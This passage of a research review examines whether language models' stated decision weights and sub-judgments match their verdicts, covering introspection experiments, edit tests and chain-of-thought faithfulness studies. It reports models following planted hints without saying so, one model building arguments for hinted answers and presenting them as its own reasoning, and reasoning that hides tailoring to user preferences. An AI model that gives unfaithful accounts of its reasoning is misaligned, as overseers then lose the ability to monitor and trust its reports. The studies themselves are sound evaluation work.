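If someone asks this model for its weights, it could correctly answer "50 and 50", because an extra point on either component raises the grade equally. It could also correctly answer "80 and 20", because argument accounts for most of the difference between the best and worst essays. A researcher who compares one kind of weight with the other will find a 30-point gap on each component, even though the model has described itself accurately. In a class where the ranges were reversed, the same rule would give 20 and 80.

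The same mistake can spoil a constrained regression. Entering 0.8 and 0.2 as weights per point would make a true statement of the weights look false. First dividing each stated weight by the range of its scores (80 ÷ 8 and 20 ÷ 2) gives the correct weights per point, which are equal.

It is better to put the range into the question, for example by asking how much it matters whether an essay gets 2 or 10 for argument, and to multiply the recovered weight by the same range. For choices between two options, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, first divide the difference between the options by the range:

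dᵢ = (value of component i in option A − value in option B) ÷ (highest possible value − lowest possible value)

They then fit a logistic regression of the choices on these differences, and rescale its weights bᵢ so that the largest has a size of 100:

recovered weightᵢ = 100 × bᵢ ÷ largest |b|

The rescaling matters because the raw weights in a logistic regression grow as choices become more consistent. A language model that nearly always picks the option it rates higher will have larger raw weights than a more erratic model with the same priorities. To compare these weights with stated weights given as points out of 100, a researcher can divide each raw weight by the sum of their absolute values instead of by the largest absolute value.

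Correlating stated and recovered weights avoids having to put them on a common scale, but it can hide a real difference. If a model states weights of 60, 55 and 50 but uses 60, 30 and 0, the correlation is 1, even though the third component has a stated weight close to the other two and no effect on the overall judgment.

### How well people know their own weights

People often make errors of this kind. Reviewing the research in 1971, Slovic and Lichtenstein noted that judges overestimate the importance of minor components and underestimate that of the few major ones. In an experiment that Summers and colleagues published in 1970, 98% of the students reported using all four of the components available, but only 26% measurably did. (A regression can miss a small influence, so the true figure may have been somewhat higher.)

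*Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights* (John and Edwards, 1978) disputed the pessimistic view that many psychologists had taken from this research. In its first experiment, nine students learned to price diamonds by studying 100 examples with their correct prices. Each diamond was rated from 0 to 10 on four attributes. Each point added 400 to the price for carats, 200 for cut, 100 for clarity and 50 for colour, and the price also included a little random noise. The students then ranked the attributes and gave them ratio weights.

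Across this experiment and a second one, prices computed from the stated weights closely matched those from the true rule. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because in the first experiment pricing by carats alone would have given a correlation of 0.84 with the true prices. The stated weights reproduced the students' own estimates less well. Over the last 50 diamonds, the median correlation was 0.70 for ratio weights and 0.72 for rankings, compared with 0.80 for weights recovered by regression. For three of the nine students, neither kind of stated weight fitted how they had been pricing. Some people can apparently learn a rule well enough to describe it without applying it reliably, so they seem to have more insight when their stated weights are compared with the rule than when they are compared with their own judgments.

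The answer also depends on what counts as a good result. In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, Reilly and Doherty (1992) had students assess possible roommates. The average correlation between stated and recovered weights was roughly 0.4 with six unrelated characteristics, and 0.7 with twelve that varied together as they do in real life. They pointed out that the same correlation can be evidence of insight, because it is above zero, or of poor insight, because it is well below one.

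Another possible measure is whether people can recognize their own policies. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from sets that included their colleagues'. They were no better at identifying the policy they had stated than the one recovered from their decisions.

More recent results are more favourable to people. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found average correlations of 0.57 to 0.86 across their studies, higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

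### Instilling random weights in a model

A language model could score well on such a test without any self-knowledge. If it chooses flats as most people would, it can describe its weights by predicting what most people want. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ruled this out by giving models preferences that nobody could guess.

The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each with one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a condo. Each type of decision had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, with random weights between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (trained the finished models further) on 50 choices per decision-maker. The training examples included the options and choices but not the weights.

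Each model then made 50 new choices for each decision-maker. The weights recovered from these choices correlated with the random ones at 0.84 (GPT-4o) and 0.87 (GPT-4o-mini), so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the researchers showed the model two options and asked it to report only how heavily it was weighting each attribute, so it couldn't work out its weights by looking back at its choices. They averaged the answers to ten such prompts for each decision-maker.

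| Correlation between stated and recovered weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| *Random weights* | | |
| Reports from the original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| *The model's own weights for new decision-makers* | | |
| Before training on accurate reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
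| After training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The near-zero correlations in the top row show that common sense can't explain the reports. But a correlation of 0.54 is modest. If the weights were normally distributed around zero, the stated weight would have the wrong sign about a third of the time. The reports are probably somewhat better than they look, because estimates of five weights from only 50 choices are noisy.

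For the third row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The models therefore had to report weights that no training example had stated. The last two rows cover 100 new decision-makers for whom the models had no instilled preferences, which is closer to the situation of someone checking an ordinary model. The training helped here too.

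Part of the gain may come from learning how to use the scale. In the prompt that Atkinson and colleagues print, which follows the original, the model has to report "how heavily" it weighted each attribute from −100 to 100, but the prompt doesn't explain what a negative number means. A model that prefers cheap hotels could reasonably answer +80 for price, meaning that price matters a lot. Examples of correct reports would teach it to write −80 instead, which would raise the correlation without improving self-knowledge. Comparing the sizes of the weights without their signs would show how much of the gain this explains.

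### Recalling a fact or observing a decision

A model could report its weights accurately without observing its decision. Fine-tuning might have stored a fact such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", which the model uses when it chooses and recalls when someone asks. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the models were introspecting. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, say the experiment controls well for guessing from the prompt, but repeat that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge instead of real-time monitoring.

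Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states that the prompt alone doesn't reveal, and the model must represent those states as its own, instead of merely being affected by them. Their experiments show why accuracy isn't enough. In earlier work, models had detected when researchers tampered with their internal activity. Singh and colleagues added cases in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, and four open models often reported tampering in those cases too. The models may have detected only that something was unusual.

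A stored fact about a model's weights is good enough for checking coherence as long as it remains true. But a model may depart from its usual weights, perhaps because of an odd case or an instruction in the prompt. A model that observed its own decision could then report the change, while one that recalled a stored fact would give its usual weights. Plunkett and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because its models always used one fixed set of weights for each decision-maker.

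Asking a model for a number may also change the state it is supposed to measure. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) had eight small and medium-sized models rate states such as happiness and interest during conversations, and compared the ratings with estimates of the same states from the models' internal activity. Where ratings and estimates were related at all, estimates taken before the question explained 2.0% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 13.6% for estimates taken afterward. The question shifted the estimates considerably, but so did an unrelated question about the length of the last response. This evidence is indirect because it concerns moods rather than decision weights, but it is a reason to doubt that a weight stated after a decision describes the model's state when it decided.

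### Looking for the source of accurate reports

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models whose internals they could examine. They found that a model can learn to apply weights well before it learns to report them. After 1,000 training steps, the largest model's choices matched the random weights well (0.82), but its stated weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with the recovered ones. By step 3,000, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training still contained no reports. The smaller models learned to choose about as well as the largest but never learned to report their weights accurately, and for two of them the correlation between stated and recovered weights was negative.

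The researchers then looked for a difference inside the models. They trained pairs of small add-ons, called adapters, with one of each pair built on the early version of the largest model and the other on the late version. Each adapter was trained to have the preferences of one new character. They kept 32 pairs in which the early adapter reported inaccurately and the late one accurately. For each adapter, they estimated how much every part contributed to choices and to reports. They compared the two patterns using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two lists of numbers are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones.

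So accurate reports tend to draw on the same parts of the model as the choices they describe. This is evidence that reports and choices have a common cause, but a single stored preference behind both would produce the same overlap, so the objection about stored facts remains. The comparison also can't separate accurate reporting from other effects of longer training, because every model with accurate reports was built on the later version.

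The method also cannot yet certify an individual model. The scores of the two groups overlap, and some accurate reporters have low similarity. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these might be "correct confabulators", which give the right weights through a process unconnected to the decision.

### Telling a model which weights to use

A user can also supply the weights instead of asking the model for them. Comparing the supplied weights with the recovered ones then shows whether the model follows instructions about weighting. Weller and Barkett tested this on their fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights and on 1,000 German consumer credit decisions. They recovered the court's and the bank's weights from past decisions, then described each feature to the models as a strong, moderate or weak indicator.

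They measured agreement by the cosine similarity between the model's weights and the institution's. Three models illustrate the contrast between the two settings:

| | Court, before | Court, after | Bank, before | Bank, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.21 | 0.70 | −0.25 | −0.06 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.06 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.84 | 0.89 | −0.03 | 0.21 |

On the court cases, similarity rose for eight of the ten models, and the gain was statistically significant for three that had started lower. Models that already agreed closely with the court had little room to improve. On the credit cases, all five models tested moved towards the bank's weights, but none got above 0.21.

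Weller and Barkett partly attribute the poor result to the models' tendency to avoid using legally protected characteristics. After the instruction, the average weight on the applicant's current account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and the weight on the length of the loan from 0.06 to 0.18. The weight on sex and marital status stayed at about 0.08, half the bank's 0.16. The weight on being a foreign worker fell in four of the five models, although the bank had given it 0.13.

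This reluctance may well be real, but it explains very little of the low similarity. A model that ignored these two characteristics and copied all the bank's other weights would still have a cosine similarity of at least 0.84, so the models must also have differed from the bank on many ordinary features. Each model decided consistently, since a regression on the features predicted its untreated decisions very well. But the models agreed with the bank's decisions only about as often as expected by chance.

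Some of the gap could also be noise. Before the instruction, DeepSeek-v3.2 approved only 33 of the 600 applicants in the comparison (5.5%), too few for a regression to estimate dozens of weights precisely. Fitting the weights separately on two halves of the cases and comparing the results would show how high the similarity could be.

Weller and Barkett also told the models how their weights had differed from the institution's and asked them to correct themselves. The results were erratic. On the court cases, Claude Haiku rose to 0.70, while Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 0.84 to 0.50. On the credit cases, after being told that it had approved fewer applicants than the bank's historical 70%, Grok went from approving 37.5% to 99.5%.

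The credit study also directly compares stated and recovered weights. Claude labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, but the weight recovered for that status was only 0.15 before the instruction and 0.03 after it. Weller and Barkett treat this as a gap between stated reasoning and behaviour. However, they standardised the features, so a status that nearly all applicants share would get a small weight even if it decided the outcome for the few who differ. The label and the weight could then both be right, for the same reason that "50 and 50" and "80 and 20" can both describe one way of grading essays.

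## What a match or a mismatch shows about faithfulness

Neither a match nor a mismatch between a model's overall verdict and its stated sub-judgments directly shows whether the model reached the verdict in the way its answers suggest. Comparing the answers tests whether they are coherent, but faithfulness depends on how the model produced them.

### From a mismatch to unfaithfulness

Suppose a model scores an essay 8 for argument and 8 for style but gives it 4 overall, when the overall grade should be the average. To conclude that the grade didn't rest on the scores, a researcher needs five premises:

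1. *The model presented the scores as its grounds for the grade.* This holds if the model wrote down the scores and then derived the grade from them. It fails if the scores came from separate sessions, where nobody asked the model to explain the grade. Separate sessions are better for measuring coherence, but a mismatch between them shows only that the model's assessments don't fit together. To test faithfulness, the researcher has to ask for the grounds, or tell the model what they should be.
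2. *Nothing else was supposed to affect the grade.* The model may have noticed plagiarism. Comparing the residuals with unlisted features of the essays can reveal such influences.
3. *The average was the right rule.* At least one supposed contradiction in LogiMed-RoB was correct under Cochrane's actual guidance. Running experts' answers through the rule is a quick check, because a rule that the experts also break is probably too strict.
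4. *The model understood the questions alike.* "Overall" could mean quality in one session and readiness for publication in another. A joint prompt can help to rule this out.
5. *The mismatch isn't noise.* Checking this takes repeated and reworded questions.

Even if all five hold, the model may have based the grade on the scores and combined them badly. A mismatch is stronger evidence when the verdict matches another recognisable calculation. For example, DeepSeek V4-Pro's verdict on the batteries exactly matched the overall success rate for slow charging, so the model almost certainly used that rate instead of weighting the two production lines.

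| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The residual changes sign when the question is repeated or reworded | Noise |
| The mismatch disappears in a joint prompt | Different readings of the questions, or answers that the model could reconcile but didn't |
| Residuals rise with essay length or another unlisted feature | A missing component, or noisy component scores |
| Human experts break the rule on the same cases | A wrong rule |
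| The mismatch disappears when a program applies the rule | Difficulty in combining the components |
| The verdict equals the result of another simple rule | Use of that other rule |
| A component changes, but the verdict doesn't respond | A verdict that doesn't rest on that component |

### Why a match doesn't establish the causal order

If the scores and the grade agree, the model may have based the grade on its score for the argument. It may also have decided on the grade first and chosen the score to fit, or based both on a general impression of the essay. The score is a faithful account of the grade only in the first case.

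A regression can't tell these processes apart. Take one component that has a correlation of 0.8 with the verdict, and measure everything in standard deviations:

| Process | Component | Verdict | Change in verdict if someone raises the component by 1 | Change in component if someone raises the verdict by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component produces verdict | Varies by itself | 0.8 × component + noise | 0.8 | 0 |
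| Verdict produces component | 0.8 × verdict + noise | Varies by itself | 0 | 0.8 |
| Impression produces both | 0.89 × impression + noise | 0.89 × impression + noise | 0 | 0 |

If everything is normally distributed and the noise has the right variance, all three processes produce exactly the same scatter of points, so even unlimited data couldn't tell them apart. Adding components doesn't help, because a hidden impression, combined with real correlations between the qualities of the essays, can reproduce any pattern of correlations among the scores.

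Separate sessions help only a little, because the model may still silently form an overall view before it scores the argument. To tell the processes apart, a researcher has to change the component or the verdict from outside and observe the effect.

### Editing the case

One intervention is to edit the case so that a single component should change, as Bhat and Varma did when they damaged one trait of a text at a time. It is most informative if the researcher asks for both the component and the verdict again:

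| | Verdict changes | Verdict stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Component changes** | The verdict may rest on the component | The verdict probably doesn't rest on it, if the rule implies a change |
| **Component stays the same** | The edit affected the verdict by another route | The model missed the change or gave it no importance |

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured only models' verdicts. They edited scientific claims to go further beyond the evidence, for example by extending a finding from one river basin to all basins, or by deleting "may". They kept 246 edits for which at least two of three human annotators confirmed the intended change. Another 96 harmless edits altered only the format, tone or word order. Seven models judged the claims, and the researchers set each model's threshold so that at least 90% of the harmless edits left its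 verdict unchanged.

On average, the models kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Deleting a hedge changed the verdict 21% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most sensitive model, changed its verdict on 56% of the edits that mattered. Some of this insensitivity may come from the threshold, since a model's grade can fall without crossing it. The insensitivity would count against faithfulness only if the models noticed the changes and gave them little weight. They may instead have missed the changes, and the results can't show which happened because the models didn't rate the strength of each claim separately.

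Stable verdicts can also come from a judge that gives almost everything the same answer. In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures of an agent moving through a simple grid world and asked whether it had completed its task. GPT-5.4 gave the same verdicts whether the pictures came as one storyboard or separately, but it accepted only 6% of the successful runs. Qwen3-235B accepted 67% of them but never distinguished a success from its matched failure, in which the researchers had changed one detail of the world so that the same actions no longer worked.

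Editing the case still can't fully separate a component's influence from that of a general impression. Deleting the evidence from an essay may lower the model's impression of the whole essay, which then lowers both the evidence score and the grade. If the scores for untouched qualities also fall, a general impression is the more likely explanation.

### Replacing a component

A more direct test keeps the case the same and changes what the model wrote about it. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on 12 open models, using four tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer. The models graded chemistry answers with a weighted checklist, checked claims through a list of yes-or-no questions, tested statements against a table by writing a database query, and predicted the output of short programs by tracing their variables. The researchers then edited the checklist,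 list, query or trace, gave it back to the model with the original case, and asked for the answer again.

Averaged over the 12 models, the share of answers that followed from the components was:

| Task | Model's own components | Edited components | Both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Fact-checking | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Table statements | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Program output | 46% | 30% | 23% |

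A model has to follow both its own checklist and the edited one to pass in the last column of figures, but only its own to pass in the first, so there would be a gap between the columns even if the edits made no difference. Somov and colleagues emphasise this gap and treat it as a sign that the models' apparent faithfulness is fragile. But Qwen-3 32B followed its own chemistry checklist 85% of the time, the edited one 86%, and both 75%. Its 10-point gap comes from occasional mistakes in adding up the checklist, not from ignoring the edits.

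Comparing the first two columns avoids this problem. The edits made little difference in chemistry but reduced agreement by about 15 points in fact-checking and 16 in program output. For the largest model, Qwen3-235B, agreement on program output fell from 74% to 17%. Somov and colleagues suggest that strong coding models work out the output from the program itself rather than from the trace. The fact-checking result fits this explanation too, since the models could judge 82% of the claims correctly without the list of questions. The components seem to matter least when the model can reach an answer without them.

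A model may also have a good reason to reject an edited component. If someone changes "the answer balances the equation" to false when the equation clearly balances, a model that ignores the edit may still have relied on its own correct checklist the first time. The researchers tried telling models that the edited components took priority. For Qwen-3 8B, the strongest version of this instruction raised the share of cases passed both times from 52% to 63% in chemistry but lowered it from 31% to 21% in fact-checking.

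In another experiment, eight models passed the components to a program that applied the rule for them. The gap fell below three points in most cases, and the researchers conclude that much of it came from difficulty applying the rule. This is plausible for chemistry, where the models have to add several weights. But the program also made the task much easier, because the model only had to copy the edited components and its own opinion of the answer no longer affected the result. The experiment shows that the models could read the edits, but not that they would have relied on them when choosing an answer themselves.

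Models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one, so correcting a student's score may not correct the grade. However, the researchers could make corrections only where the model had made a mistake, and those cases were probably harder.

Training can make a model's verdicts agree more often with their stated components without making them respond to changes in those components. After Qwen-3 8B was trained on examples in which the answer followed an edited fact-checking list, its answers agreed with its own lists 93% of the time, up from 72%. The share that also followed the edited lists stayed at about 30%, which a check of the model's own answers alone would have missed.

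These were all open models, and the researchers turned off the reasoning mode of the Qwen models. Current frontier models may respond to edits differently.

### Reversing the order

If a model writes its verdict first, nothing it writes afterwards can have influenced that verdict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two open models judge answers to medical and scientific questions and write a critique either before or after each verdict. A larger model then decided whether the critique supported the verdict. The critiques written afterwards fitted the verdicts better in seven of eight settings.

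So the critique and verdict usually matched better when the critique couldn't have caused the verdict, probably because the judges wrote their critiques to fit verdicts they had already given. The two judges were fairly small, at about 3 and 20 billion parameters, and stronger ones might follow their own critiques better.

A researcher can also check whether the model gives the same overall judgments whether or not it writes out its sub-judgments first. If it does, writing them out first made no difference. The model may still have made the same assessments without writing them out first, so this doesn't prove that the sub-judgments were irrelevant.

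### What written reasoning leaves out

Researchers have asked similar questions about a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews the two main experiments from 2023. Turpin and colleagues put biasing features in prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that models followed them without mentioning them in their explanations. Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning by cutting it short, adding mistakes or paraphrasing it, and found that how much the answers depended on it varied considerably between tasks.

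These alterations test different things. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that cutting reasoning short tests whether the model needs it, while adding an error tests whether the reasoning constrains what comes next. A component score could fail the first test and pass the second if the model gives the same overall grade without writing the score down but changes the grade when someone replaces the score.

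By 2025, models trained to reason at length were still leaving out much of what influenced them. Another team, whose results Young also reviews, planted hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint had affected the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. These rates depend partly on the method used to decide whether a passage counts as an acknowledgement. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

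A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces, compared with 28.6% of their final answers. Models usually give the breakdown of a verdict in the final answer, where such omissions are more common.

Models are less likely to follow a hint without saying so when following it requires calculation. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model has to write down any calculation it can't do internally. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested this on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A simple hint stated a wrong answer in the text around the question, while a complex hint made the model calculate which wrong answer was meant. All 11 models followed simple hints, often without saying so. GPT-5.5 chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage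 points more often than it chose the same answer when there was no hint. With complex hints, the rate of unacknowledged following fell close to the no-hint rate for most models.

A capable model can probably apply most rules for combining components without writing anything down. It can average five scores or find the worst of five ratings this way, so it doesn't have to reveal how it reached the verdict. But Dhoot and colleagues also found that models often disclosed complex hints they could have worked out silently. This openness seems to be a habit, and further training could remove it.

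They traced part of the habit through successive training stages of one model, OLMo-3. After it was trained to imitate example responses, it would often work out the right answer, then write that the hint disagreed and that it was deferring to the hint. After training on preferences between responses, it followed hints less often. When it did follow one, it tended to start from the hinted answer, construct an argument for it, and present that argument as its own reasoning.

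Even reasoning that mentions an influence may not include an explanation of how the model used it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings. When an answer followed the preference, they checked whether the reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer to it. For every model, the reasoning included this decision less often when the information came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

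This makes it harder to check whether a list of components is complete, because a model's reasoning may give little sign that it acted on an extra consideration from a retrieved document. Instructing the models to explain how each source had shaped the answer didn't reliably help. The gap in unstated tailoring between the two channels narrowed for seven models and widened for four.

### Judgments inside the model

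Researchers can also look for the causal link in a model's internal activity. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the activity of five small open models when the models answered directly and when they answered after written reasoning. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to separate this activity into many features, which they treated as concepts. They then removed the features that were active in both cases and measured how much the probability of the answer fell.

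Removing the shared features had a much larger effect than removing random ones, so they helped produce the answer. But the amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of that effect. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median effect, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. Some important shared features never appeared in the written reasoning. A match between a verdict and its components is even less direct evidence of a shared basis, so it calls for the same caution.

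A model's internal states can also show that a mismatch isn't a change of judgment. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a proposed answer was correct, and trained a simple classifier to recover the right verdict from their internal states. They measured its success by AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. AUROC was 0.815 for the original question but 0.650 when they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*. When they removed from the classifier the few directions of internal activity that mainly reflected how the model had to express its judgment, AUROC on the negated question rose to 0.802.

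The most relevant cases are those in which a model contradicted itself, for example by answering "yes" to both a question and its negation. For these cases, Jang and colleagues trained the classifier on the model's own verdicts instead of the correct ones. This classifier could still recover the model's verdict on the original question from its internal states during the negated question, with an AUROC of 0.953. The model had apparently kept the same judgment but expressed it wrongly.

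Similarly, Laubrock found that several models answered questions about negated statements poorly before they were trained as assistants, although a classifier could use their internal states to tell almost perfectly whether statements were true. Later training fixed the answers. Failing a negation check is therefore weak evidence that a model holds two opposing views.

This evidence is limited to yes-or-no judgments in models of up to 32 billion parameters. A classifier can also find information that the model doesn't use. Jang and colleagues partly addressed this by pushing the internal states along the classifier's direction, which shifted the verdicts, but they don't claim to have found the mechanism.

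### Do separate answers express one belief?

Calling a mismatch a contradiction assumes that both answers express the same belief. Someone who gives a storm a 40% chance on Monday and 60% on Tuesday may have changed their mind. A model answering in two separate sessions may also have formed a different assessment each time, although it hasn't changed its mind in the same sense, because neither session has access to the other.

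Some evidence suggests that a single assessment lies behind many of a model's answers. The judgments that Jang and colleagues recovered still held when the question changed, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* could predict most of a strong model's decisions about a case from one underlying estimate. Other evidence suggests that models partly construct their assessments as they go. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, probabilities varied between chains of reasoning, and in Andrews and Sarkar's study, irrelevant notes made models' probabilities less coherent. Which description fits better probably depends on the model and the task, and a yes-or-no judgment about a short text may be much more stable than a forecast.

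If a model does form a new assessment each time, a component score from one session can't be the grounds for a verdict in another. At most, it indicates how the model would probably have scored that component in the other session. A persistent residual is still informative, even if the model has no single belief behind both scores. If its overall grades are regularly two points below what its component scores imply, a student who sees both will be misled.

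A model's verdict may not match its component judgments because it assessed the case differently in each session. One way to check is to have the model reason through the case once, then ask for the verdict and the components in separate continuations of that reasoning. If the mismatch mostly disappears, the separate assessments were probably the cause. If it remains, the problem is more likely to be how the model turns one assessment into several answers.

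## Deciding which answer to use when they disagree

Whatever caused a mismatch, the person who has to give the grade or act on the forecast needs a single answer. There are six ways to get one:

| Option | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Keep the verdict | The model judges whole cases better than their parts, or has noticed something the components leave out |
| Use the implied verdict | The components are accurate and complete, and the rule is right |
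| Adjust all the answers until they fit | The rule is right, and every answer is partly to blame |
| Fit a formula to human ratings | People's ratings are the right target, and new cases will resemble the rated ones |
| Ask again with the components in view | The model will use the components to correct its verdict |
| Pass the case to a person | The person does better on these cases, and mismatches pick out the cases that need attention |

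A mismatch between a model's overall verdict and the verdict implied by its sub-judgments doesn't show which one to use. For Potash's batteries, the implied verdict was right and the overall verdict was wrong, but a misspecified rule can produce a wrong implied verdict even when every sub-judgment is correct.

### Rebuilding a classification from its parts

Joy's study of September 2026 compared the first two options on 2,500 texts. Two systems, Jev and Laya, sorted each text into narrow categories that belonged to broader ones. The CLINC150 dataset, for example, has 150 types of request, such as paying a bill, grouped into ten areas, such as banking. Each system chose directly among all the narrow categories. It also gave a probability for each broad category, and a probability for each narrow category assuming the broad one containing it was correct. Multiplying these two probabilities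 gives the narrow category's rebuilt probability.

Joy also tried routing, which picks the most likely broad category and then the most likely label within it. Routing can miss the most likely label overall. If two categories have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and the top labels within them have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.90 respectively, routing picks the first label (0.55 × 0.51 ≈ 0.28) although the second is more likely (0.45 × 0.90 ≈ 0.41).

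| Dataset (texts) | System | Direct accuracy | Routed | Rebuilt | Calibration error, direct | Calibration error, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (500) | Jev | 72.2% | 57.0% | 60.4% | 0.058 | 0.079 |
| | Laya | 28.8% | 33.4% | 34.4% | 0.203 | 0.169 |
| CLINC150 (1,000) | Jev | 91.0% | 64.6% | 68.1% | 0.020 | 0.048 |
| | Laya | 23.1% | 33.9% | 44.4% | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| MASSIVE (1,000) | Jev | 83.3% | 65.9% | 66.9% | 0.036 | 0.061 |
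| | Laya | 23.8% | 32.9% | 33.0% | 0.046 | 0.124 |

On CLINC150, rebuilding lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 points and raised Laya's by 21.3. Accuracy changed in the same direction for each on the other two datasets, and all six 95% intervals for the change exclude zero.

Jev lost accuracy because it was worse at the broad question than at the narrow one. On CLINC150 it picked the right area only 68.3% of the time, even though its direct labels were right 91.0% of the time and so fell in the right area at least that often. For the request "can you help me pay my electricity bill", Jev gave the correct label, paying a bill, a probability of 1. But when choosing an area, it favoured utilities and gave banking, where the dataset puts bills, a probability of zero. The correct label therefore got zero too, and the rebuilt answer was "calculator". Here it would be better to infer the area from the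 direct label probabilities, by adding them up within each area.

Laya had the opposite problem, choosing the right area 40.4% of the time but the right label only 23.1% of the time when it had to choose among all 150. Rebuilding Laya's answers corrected 337 of them but spoiled 124 of the 231 that had been right. The number of options, their order, the instructions and one of Laya's calibration settings all changed between the direct and the divided questions, so the study can't establish which change made the difference.

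Both systems were badly incoherent, so a user could not have chosen between their answers on the basis of incoherence alone. Stability when the options were reordered was a better guide. When Joy shuffled the options on CLINC150, Laya's direct answer changed in 61.7% of comparisons and its rebuilt answer in 41.7%. For Jev, the figures were 5.8% and 19.2%. In five of the six combinations of system and dataset, the answer that changed less was more accurate. The exception was Jev on TREC, where the two answers were almost equally stable. This check is easy to run and needs no labels, though Joy shuffled the options for only 30 texts per dataset.

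On MASSIVE, rebuilding made Laya more accurate but less well calibrated. Its direct answers were 23.8% accurate, and their average confidence was within five points of that. Someone who only needs a label should prefer the rebuilt answer. Someone who sends low-confidence requests to a person should first recalibrate the rebuilt probabilities, which can be done without changing the top label.

### Adjusting forecasts to remove arbitrage

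A forecaster can adjust all its answers until they obey the laws of probability, rather than choosing one over another. Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster to do this. It takes a question, generates related ones, and gets a forecast for each. It then finds the coherent set of forecasts that would earn the largest guaranteed profit in bets against the original ones, and keeps the new forecast for the original question.

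Suppose a model gives a rate cut a probability of 0.5, a rise in house prices after a cut 0.8, and both together 0.2. The first two imply 0.4 for both. Paleka and colleagues' formulas for the chain rule give:

| | Model's answer | Adjusted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rate cut | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Prices rise if there is a cut | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The adjusted answers are coherent, since 0.41 × 0.71 ≈ 0.29. The new verdict is easy to find by hand, because the formulas put it halfway between the verdict and the implied verdict in log-odds:

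(log-odds of 0.2 + log-odds of 0.4) ÷ 2 = (−1.39 − 0.41) ÷ 2 = −0.90, which is a probability of 0.29

The method therefore gives the two answers equal weight. If the original components were right, it corrects only part of the error in the verdict and makes two correct components wrong.

The guaranteed profit means that the adjusted set as a whole gets a better logarithmic score whatever happens, but any single forecast can get worse. For example, if there is no rate cut, the forecast that both events happen was better at 0.20 than at 0.29. This matters because ArbitrageForecaster keeps only one forecast from each set.

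Paleka and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on questions drawn from news articles. They applied each adjustment up to four times. Lower Brier scores are better:

| Adjustment | Brier score before | After one round | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.185 | 0.204 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.185 | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Negation, then paraphrase | 0.185 | 0.188 | 0.202 |
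| Total probability | 0.185 | 0.172 | 0.173 |

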